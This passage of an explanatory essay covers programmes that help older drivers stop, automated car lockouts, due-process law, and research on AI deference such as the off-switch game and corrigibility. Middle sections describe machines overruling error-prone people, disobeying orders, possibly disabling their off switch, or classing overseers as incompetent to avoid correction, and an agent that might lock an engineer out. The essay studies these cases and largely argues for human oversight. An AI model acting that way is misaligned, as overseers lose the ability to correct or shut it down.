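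Dickerson and colleagues found only three controlled studies of programmes that help people stop driving, the same three that a 2017 review had found. All had serious weaknesses, such as small samples or many dropouts. In Canada, people with dementia who joined a 16-week support group about driving had lower depression scores than those in an ordinary Alzheimer's support group, but the researchers had not assigned people at random. An American course of four two-hour classes for relatives of drivers with cognitive impairment made the relatives more confident and improved communication about driving.

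The third study, *Effect of a group intervention to promote older adults' adjustment* (2014), was a randomised trial of an Australian programme now called CarFreeMe, which covers grief, other transport and planning a life without a car. The 131 participants had stopped driving or planned to stop within a year. Researchers have since adapted the programme for people with traumatic injuries and for people with dementia. George, Barr and colleagues (2022) tested the injury version in *Effects of the CarFreeMe Traumatic Injuries, a Community Mobility Group Intervention*, and Peterson, Ingvalson and colleagues (2024) tested the dementia version in *CarFreeMe™-Dementia*.

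A decision aid is less demanding, because it only helps people think through whether to stop driving. In *IS IT TIME TO STOP DRIVING?*, Omeragic, Meador and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned drivers aged 70 and over to see either an online aid or ordinary information from the web.

| Programme | People and design | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| CarFreeMe for older adults | 131 people, randomised | 5.9 outings a week against 4.4 just after the programme, with no significant difference three months later |
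| CarFreeMe for traumatic injuries | 20 people, randomised | More use of public transport and better quality of life, but no more outings |
| CarFreeMe for dementia | 50 families, no control group | Fewer depressive symptoms in drivers, less isolation and strain in relatives |
| Online decision aid | 301 people, randomised | Conflict about the decision 12.3 against 15.2, knowledge 88.9 against 79.9, no difference in confidence |

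An extra 1.5 outings a week would be a worthwhile gain if it lasted. Three months later, participants in the trial of older adults were still more satisfied with their transport, but so many had dropped out that the longer-term effect is uncertain. Participants also walked more just after the programme. This was counted as a success in the trial, but walking may raise their risk of injury on the road.

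The decision aid's effects were small. Conflict was already low in both groups on a 100-point scale, and the trial didn't measure whether anyone drove less or crashed less. It also excluded people with significant cognitive impairment, who are among the drivers a car would be most likely to flag.

The dementia results come from comparing the same families before and after the programme, so some might have adjusted without help. Peterson and colleagues think a randomised trial is still needed. ANZCTR's *Rolling it out* (2018), an entry in the region's trial registry, says an Australian one has finished recruiting but lists no results. For now, there is better evidence that these programmes help people for a few weeks than that they prevent the lasting harms of giving up driving. Because the effects fade, Sasaki and colleagues conclude that support should continue over time and start while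 people still drive.

### Do driverless taxis make it easier to stop?

CarFreeMe can only teach people to use the transport their town already has, but driverless taxis are adding to the options in some places. Waymo sells driverless rides in several American cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. For people who live there, losing the ability to drive is less limiting than it was a few years ago.

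How much less depends partly on fares. Suppose, to take invented prices, that the woman's car costs her $4,000 a year and a ride costs $15. Selling the car would pay for about 267 rides a year, or two and a half return trips a week. If she went out 4.4 times a week, like the control group in the CarFreeMe trial, and always took a taxi, she would spend about $6,900 a year. Someone who makes a few short trips could therefore save money by giving up the car, but someone with a busy week, or a sister 30 miles away, could not.

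Driverless taxis suit people who can no longer drive but can still travel alone, such as a man with poor eyesight and a good memory. He would need an app he can read, or someone to book for him. People in villages may have no service. A wheelchair user needs a vehicle with a ramp, and someone who is unsteady may need help walking to the door, which a human driver can offer. A woman with moderate dementia might get out at the wrong house. Her daughter could book and track each ride, but would then have a say in where her mother goes.

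Habit is another obstacle. Dickerson and colleagues cite a survey in seven countries that found 60% to 93% of older respondents never used transport such as buses, trains or taxis. The woman would probably cope better if she took a few rides in driverless taxis while she still had her car. There is little evidence yet on whether these taxis reduce depression or isolation among former drivers.

### How present procedures fail

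Between a quarter and a half of Americans with mild to moderate dementia still drive, according to *Patient Autonomy, Public Safety, and Drivers with Cognitive Decline*, an article in the *UC Irvine Law Review*. Testing every older driver would be intrusive and expensive, but waiting until someone crashes endangers other people. Without a good official procedure, some doctors ignore the problem and others press relatives to take away the keys. After a crash, people sometimes sue the relatives for not taking them away.

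The article argues that earlier reforms often failed because they relied too heavily on one party. It proposes connecting the doctor with the licensing agency and giving each clear responsibilities. This would spare a daughter from acting as her mother's examiner and keep the medical opinion separate from the legal decision. But patients already hide problems from doctors who can report them, and a closer connection could make this worse. Patients would have less to fear if a report usually led to a road test or a restriction rather than a suspension.

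How doctors tell people to stop driving also matters. Dickerson and colleagues found that decisions to stop driving often come abruptly, in a crisis, and leave everyone dissatisfied. They recommend explaining how the test results relate to driving, giving the explanation in writing, and recording who received it.

### When must a hearing come first?

The US Constitution bars the government from taking away someone's liberty or property without *due process*, meaning fair procedures. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out how to decide which procedures are fair. George Eldridge received disability benefits until officials concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled. He argued that they should have given him a hearing before stopping the payments.

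The Court weighed how much the person stood to lose against the government's interest, including the cost of extra safeguards. It also considered the risk that the existing procedure would produce a wrong decision, and how much those safeguards would reduce that risk. The Court ruled against Eldridge, partly because the decision he was challenging rested mostly on medical reports and he could get back pay if he won a later hearing. The dissenting justices pointed out that his family had lost their home and furniture in the meantime.

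The parties also disagreed about how often officials made mistakes. Hearings had reversed 58.6% of the decisions appealed to them, but only 3.3% of all decisions. Neither figure is the error rate, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while others give up even though they are right. A carmaker couldn't work out its error rate from successful appeals alone either, especially if its customers had memory loss and struggled with the forms.

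Three years later, in *Mackey v. Montrym*, the Court applied the test to driving. Massachusetts suspended a driver's licence for 90 days if police arrested him for drunk driving and reported that he had refused a breath test. Donald Montrym lost his licence this way after a collision. The Court accepted that the state could never fully make up for a wrongful suspension, but upheld the law by five votes to four. The suspension was short, the police had witnessed the facts they reported, and a driver could ask for a hearing on the day he handed in his licence.

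The dissenting judges doubted that safety required such haste, since a driver who took and failed the test kept his licence until he was convicted. The Court had required a hearing before suspension in an earlier, less urgent case, *Bell v. Burson* (1971). Georgia had suspended an uninsured clergyman's licence after a child cycled into his car, without considering whether he was at fault.

These rules bind governments, so they wouldn't usually apply to a carmaker acting on its own, but the three questions still help in judging the woman's car. She has a lot to lose, and nobody can give her back the visits she misses. If she has a 32% chance of being unfit to drive, locking the car would be wrong about two times in three. A road test would greatly reduce that risk.

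The public interest in locking the car before the test is fairly small. The average driver of her age has a police-reported crash about once in 46 years. Even if she crashed five times as often, her chance of having such a crash during a two-week wait would be about 1 in 240. For a gradual decline like hers, the test and a hearing should normally come first. If the car recorded her driving the wrong way down a motorway, her case would be closer to *Mackey*, and an immediate lock with a hearing the next day would be easier to defend.

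### What a fair lock would include

If the car does lock first, it should give her a reason she can check. If it tells her that she crossed the centre line nine times last week and includes the recordings, she can reply that roadworks had closed her lane. A driving score of 41 would give her nothing to dispute. The car should also keep the recordings, its software version and its warning log, and give her a copy. Otherwise a reviewer would see only the carmaker's conclusion.

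A person should review the lock within a day or two, and the driver should be able to request this by phone, with her daughter's help if she wants it. The reviewer needs the power to unlock the car and should work for the licensing agency rather than the carmaker, which might fear being sued if the driver crashed. A reviewer who only confirmed that the software had produced a low score would add very little.

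She should then get a prompt road test. In the earlier example, a test wrongly flagged 95 fit drivers out of 1,000. If each lost their car for 90 days, they would lose 8,550 days of driving in total. If they instead took a road test after 14 days that was right 90% of the time, and those who passed got their car back, the total would fall to about 2,050. But as before, a few unfit drivers would also pass.

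Finally, the lock should have an end date, as the suspension in Massachusetts did. Without one, a woman who doesn't know how to appeal could lose her car for good because nobody looked at her case again. But the interlock studies show the danger of relying on a date alone. The agency could schedule the road test well before the lock runs out and extend the lock only if she failed or refused the test. If the agency didn't arrange a test in time, she would get her car back, which would give the agency a reason to hurry.

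Control can be given back in stages. A driver recovering from a stroke could start with quiet streets in daylight and add faster roads after further tests. Someone with progressive dementia may never pass again, and making her repeat the test every three months would be cruel. The agency could instead let its decision stand unless new evidence appeared, such as a changed diagnosis, and put the money for further tests towards her taxi fares.

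## Who should have the last word, the person or the machine?

A reviewer who can unlock the woman's car has the last word over its software. It is harder to decide whether the woman should be able to cancel the lock, because the car would lock only if there were some reason to doubt her. Computer scientists have studied a simplified version of this problem, in which a machine can let a person switch it off or stop her from doing so.

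### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that is built to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. The machine moves first. It can act at once without consulting her, propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off, or switch itself off, which is worth zero.

Suppose the action is locking the woman's car, and there is a 32% chance she is unfit to drive, as in the earlier example. Locking the car gains 4 points if she is unfit and loses 1 point if she is fit. The system can act at once, which here means imposing a lock she can't cancel, or wait, which means imposing one she can. Assume for now that she is perfectly rational, so she accepts the lock only when it is good for her.

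| What the car does | She is unfit (32%) | She is fit (68%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks, and she can't cancel | +4 | −1 | 0.60 |
| Proposes the lock and waits | +4 (she accepts) | 0 (she cancels) | 1.28 |
| Leaves her alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better by 0.68 points, because she cancels the harmful locks and keeps the useful ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person to decide is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The gain shrinks as this uncertainty falls. If the car assigned a 99% probability to her being unfit, waiting would gain only 0.01 points.

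Now suppose she makes the wrong choice a fraction q of the time, whether she is fit or unfit. Waiting is then worth

1.28(1 − q) − 0.68q = 1.28 − 1.96q

If she is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth 1.08, the same as the earlier road test before subtracting the test's downsides, because the car is in effect using her as a test. If she is wrong more than about 35% of the time, waiting is worth less than 0.60, and the car does better by not giving her a choice. A car that was 99% sure would not wait for anyone who was wrong more than about once in 400 decisions.

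Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err more often when less is at stake. The chance that a person allows an action worth U to her is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. With β at 1, the woman would wrongly cancel a useful lock 2% of the time and wrongly accept a harmful one 27% of the time, and waiting would be worth 1.07. With β at 5, those errors rise to 31% and 45%, and waiting is worth 0.58, slightly less than locking at once.

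Making the machine extremely unsure of itself doesn't solve this, because a machine that checks everything with its owner is safe but of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need to balance a machine's uncertainty against its usefulness.

### Capacity as a number

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They think it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch, because she couldn't tell whether anything was wrong with the driving. They add that this reasoning clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Clinicians draw the same distinction when they assess decision-making capacity. In the game, β serves the same purpose as that assessment, because it determines whether the person's decision should count.

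The game also matches the law in judging errors by the person's own values rather than a doctor's. A woman who accepts a risk to see her sister makes no error if the visit is worth the risk to her. But the machine sees only that she cancelled the lock, so it can't tell whether she misjudged the danger or values the visit more than it assumed. Clinicians face the same difficulty when a patient refuses treatment.

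In other respects, the game is cruder than a capacity assessment. It has no presumption in the person's favour, so the machine overrules her whenever it calculates that doing so is even slightly better. It also includes no attempt to help her decide first. And it assumes that she knows more than the machine about whether the action is good for her. The car may know more than the woman about how she drives, even though she knows what the visit is worth.

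### When should a robot obey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot estimates what she cares about from these orders, and can then either follow each one or do what it estimates she would prefer. If its model of her is right, a robot that makes the best use of her orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better if she sometimes makes mistakes. All of this gain comes from disobedience, because a robot that follows every order can't do better than the person giving them.

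The robot can eventually gain more by disobeying an error-prone person, but it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are weaker evidence of it. This is a problem for drivers with dementia, whose abilities and habits may change before the software has learned much about them.

Disobedience can backfire if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. If the car's software counts crash risk and journey time but not time with her sister, it will treat a long drive in the rain as a mistake. In simulations, robots with such gaps obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra factors obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

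Milli and colleagues propose detecting such gaps by having the robot obey the first few orders, ten in their simulation, while checking whether its own estimates would have led it to do the same. If its estimates would often have led it to act differently, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. A car can't safely obey ten orders from a driver who may be unfit, but its maker could run a similar check on records of past trips. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

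### When each side knows something different

Even a perfectly rational person can lack facts that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

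| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the user's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So an assistant that shares its user's goals can still do better by sometimes acting without asking her.

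But if the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make the right choice every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can make the decision alone without loss. Partial communication is less reliable, and can even lead the machine to defer less. This is another reason for the car to show the woman its recordings before it locks.

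All these results assume that the machine's model is broadly sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programmers' errors in describing what people value can remove a machine's incentive to accept shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a machine may also have other sources of information, in which case it might do better by disabling its off switch, learning what it needs, and then deciding.

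Some researchers therefore want a machine to be *corrigible*, so that it lets people correct it or switch it off even when it is sure what they want. Carey suggests relying on one small, verified part of the system rather than on its whole model of human values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets out a small set of goals that guarantee corrigibility in a version of Garber's game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models when a machine should ask for human attention, since people can't check everything.

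### A machine that judges its own overseers

In the off-switch game, the machine decides whether the person is competent enough to overrule it. But the person is also the check on the machine's mistakes, and a single fault can distort how it judges both their competence and their objections. A camera knocked out of position, for example, could make the person's steering look poor and also make their objection look like a failure to recognise their own decline.

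An overconfident system can take control when it shouldn't and also stop the person from taking it back. Suppose the benefit of locking out an unfit driver (B) equals the harm of locking out a fit one (C), and a driver has a 32% chance of being unfit. If faulty software puts that chance at 99%, the car will let her cancel a lock only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time. Without the option to cancel, locking her out causes an average loss of 0.36C. If she could cancel and was wrong 10% of the time, it would produce an average gain of 0.22C.

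A machine with aims of its own would be more dangerous. The machine in the game benefits from correction because it is trying to serve the person. A machine with a different aim would gain nothing from her corrections and could avoid them by classing her as incompetent. People can't reliably tell from the outside which kind of machine they have, so a rule that lets machines overrule incompetent people has to be safe for both kinds.

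Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and still ends up placing everyone under something like a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for a person who can't. A human guardian at least answers to a court that can remove them. Krook assumes that no benefit could make up for the loss of autonomy, which seems far too strong when a car takes control for two seconds to brake. But he also argues that people who hand over their decisions lose the skill of making them. In the off-switch game, that loss of skill would be a reason for the machine to defer to people less, which would leave them with even less practice.

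### Are brief takeovers any safer?

Automatic emergency braking seems to avoid most of this danger. The car doesn't have to assess the driver's competence, and it gives control back within seconds. The driver can then complain about the system, have it repaired or, in many cars, switch it off. A needless stop can still kill someone, but it doesn't take away people's ability to correct the machine.

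A time limit on each takeover is not enough, though, because many short ones can add up to a disaster, as they did with Boeing's MCAS.

Another difficulty is scale, because a faulty update could make a million cars brake for shadows on the same morning. Doctors would not all make the same mistake at once. But the maker could withdraw the update, and a regulator could order it to, because nothing in the braking system prevents either step.

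Brief takeovers are safer if their total effect is limited, outsiders can check what triggered them, and people can still switch off or repair the machine. A lasting lock can meet the third condition only if somebody outside the car can undo it. The limits also have to be hard to change, because a two-second limit would offer little protection if the carmaker could extend it to two weeks with a software update.

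### What the law requires

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968, which most European countries have joined but the United States has not, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Under an amendment that took effect in 2016, a system that influences how a vehicle drives complies if it meets international technical regulations, even if the driver can't override it. A system that doesn't meet those regulations still complies if the driver can override it or switch it off. Since 2022, an automated system that complies with national law can also satisfy the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver.

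These rules concern vehicles on the move, and they don't clearly settle whether a car may refuse to start.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They should also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends.

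But the overseer doesn't have to be the person the system affects. An employee watching a screen could satisfy this kind of rule even if the woman in the car couldn't cancel anything. Article 14 also doesn't apply directly to ordinary cars, which the EU regulates under separate vehicle-safety laws. Neither the convention nor the Act gives the person who loses control a general right to the last word.

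### What AI developers tell their models

Companies that build general-purpose AI models publish rules for how the models should treat people. OpenAI released a new version of its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version's aims include having models use good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to "human intent and oversight".

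OpenAI warns in its updated Model Spec that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out consequences a user has overlooked, for example before she sends an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has already made. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should warn people who are being foolish but let them go ahead. It should also support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and be open about any disagreement.

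In January 2026, Anthropic published the current version of *Claude's Constitution*, the final authority on how the company wants its model, Claude, to behave. The first core value in Lawfare's list is being "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and generally favour their autonomy when a legal activity endangers only themselves. Claude may object to an instruction or decline to take part, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist the people responsible for it.

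The two companies' rules differ from the off-switch game, in which the machine stops deferring once it judges the person too error-prone. Anthropic wants Claude to accept oversight even when Claude is confident in its own judgment, so Claude would not be exempt if it judged its overseers error-prone. This gives up some of the gains that Milli and colleagues describe to protect against a machine that is confident and wrong.

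Published rules are weak evidence of how models behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its live models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic also accepts that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

### An exhausted engineer and a live database

Suppose an AI agent helps run a company's computers. At three in the morning, an engineer who has worked for 19 hours tells it to delete a database. She thinks the database is a test copy, but it holds live customer orders.

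The agent could refuse to run the command. This takes no control from her because she can still type it herself, but that also means a refusal may not save the database. The agent could do more by warning her that 4,000 customers used the database in the past hour and that the latest backup is six days old. If she has confused two names, she will probably stop. But she may have a reason the agent doesn't know about, such as cutting off an intruder who is copying customers' records.

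The agent could also alert a colleague, who can judge the situation with a clearer head. It should tell the engineer that it is doing so, and the company should have told its staff in advance that the agent might do this. A design rule in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* calls for the "minimum viable technology assertiveness", which here would mean trying the warning and the alert to a colleague before anything more forceful.

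Locking the engineer out of her account would be a revocation. The agent would be acting on its prediction of what she would want if rested, which the Model Spec tells models not to do. The lock could also keep her from repairing the database or shutting down the agent, and an agent should never be able to remove people's access to its off switch.

Still, the danger is to the company and its customers, so the engineer isn't entitled to accept it on their behalf, as Slavkovik and colleagues' rule also implies. The company could delay every deletion of a live database for ten minutes unless a second engineer approves it. With invented figures of $500 for a needless delay and $1 million for a mistaken deletion, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.05%. The delay is a temporary takeover that applies to rested and tired engineers alike, so the agent doesn't have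 to judge anyone's competence. In an emergency, the second engineer can waive it.

The company should build this delay into the database's permissions rather than rely on the agent. Mowshowitz reports that the new Model Spec lets users override the rule that a model should control the side effects of its actions, so a tired engineer could tell the agent to ignore side effects.

### Who answers for a wrong revocation?

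If the woman's car wrongly locks her out, the software can't compensate her or be disciplined. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the idea of *meaningful human control* to debates about autonomous weapons, where people worried that nobody would be responsible for a machine's decision to kill. On this view, it is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if they understand it well enough and can intervene effectively. It would therefore be unfair to blame the woman's daughter just because she held the unlocking code, if nobody had told her how the lock worked.

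A sensible starting point is to hold each party responsible for the errors it could have prevented. The maker should be responsible for a camera that slips or a score that counts a tremor as poor steering, and the owner for settings and maintenance. The woman may own her car, but a care home that owns a resident's wheelchair can set it to stop far more often than the resident needs.

A car can wrongly revoke a driver's control even when its maker has followed the rules and its software has worked as intended. Suppose an authority requires cars to lock out drivers whose chance of being unfit is at least 32%. If the software estimates that chance accurately, about 68 of every 100 drivers locked out at exactly that level will be fit to drive. The authority chose to accept those false revocations for the sake of public safety, so it should be responsible for them.

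Existing liability law covers this kind of loss poorly. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A woman who misses six visits to her sister has suffered none of these unless the loss makes her ill. The rules also exclude the company that loses its customer database, which would have to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier or on other law.

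A carmaker that has to pay when an unfit driver crashes, but not when the car locks out a fit driver, has a financial reason to design cars that lock too often. Making the carmaker pay for both kinds of mistake would reduce that bias.

When a rule makes some false revocations unavoidable, the authority could pay the affected drivers' taxi fares without requiring anyone to prove fault. In the earlier example, a test flagged 140 of 1,000 drivers, and each waited 14 days for a road test. At 4.4 outings a week and $15 a ride, return trips for one driver would cost about $264 over the two weeks. Paying for all 140 would cost about $37,000, or $37 for each driver tested. If a public authority thought that was too much to spend, it would be hard to justify making the drivers it had wrongly stopped pay instead.
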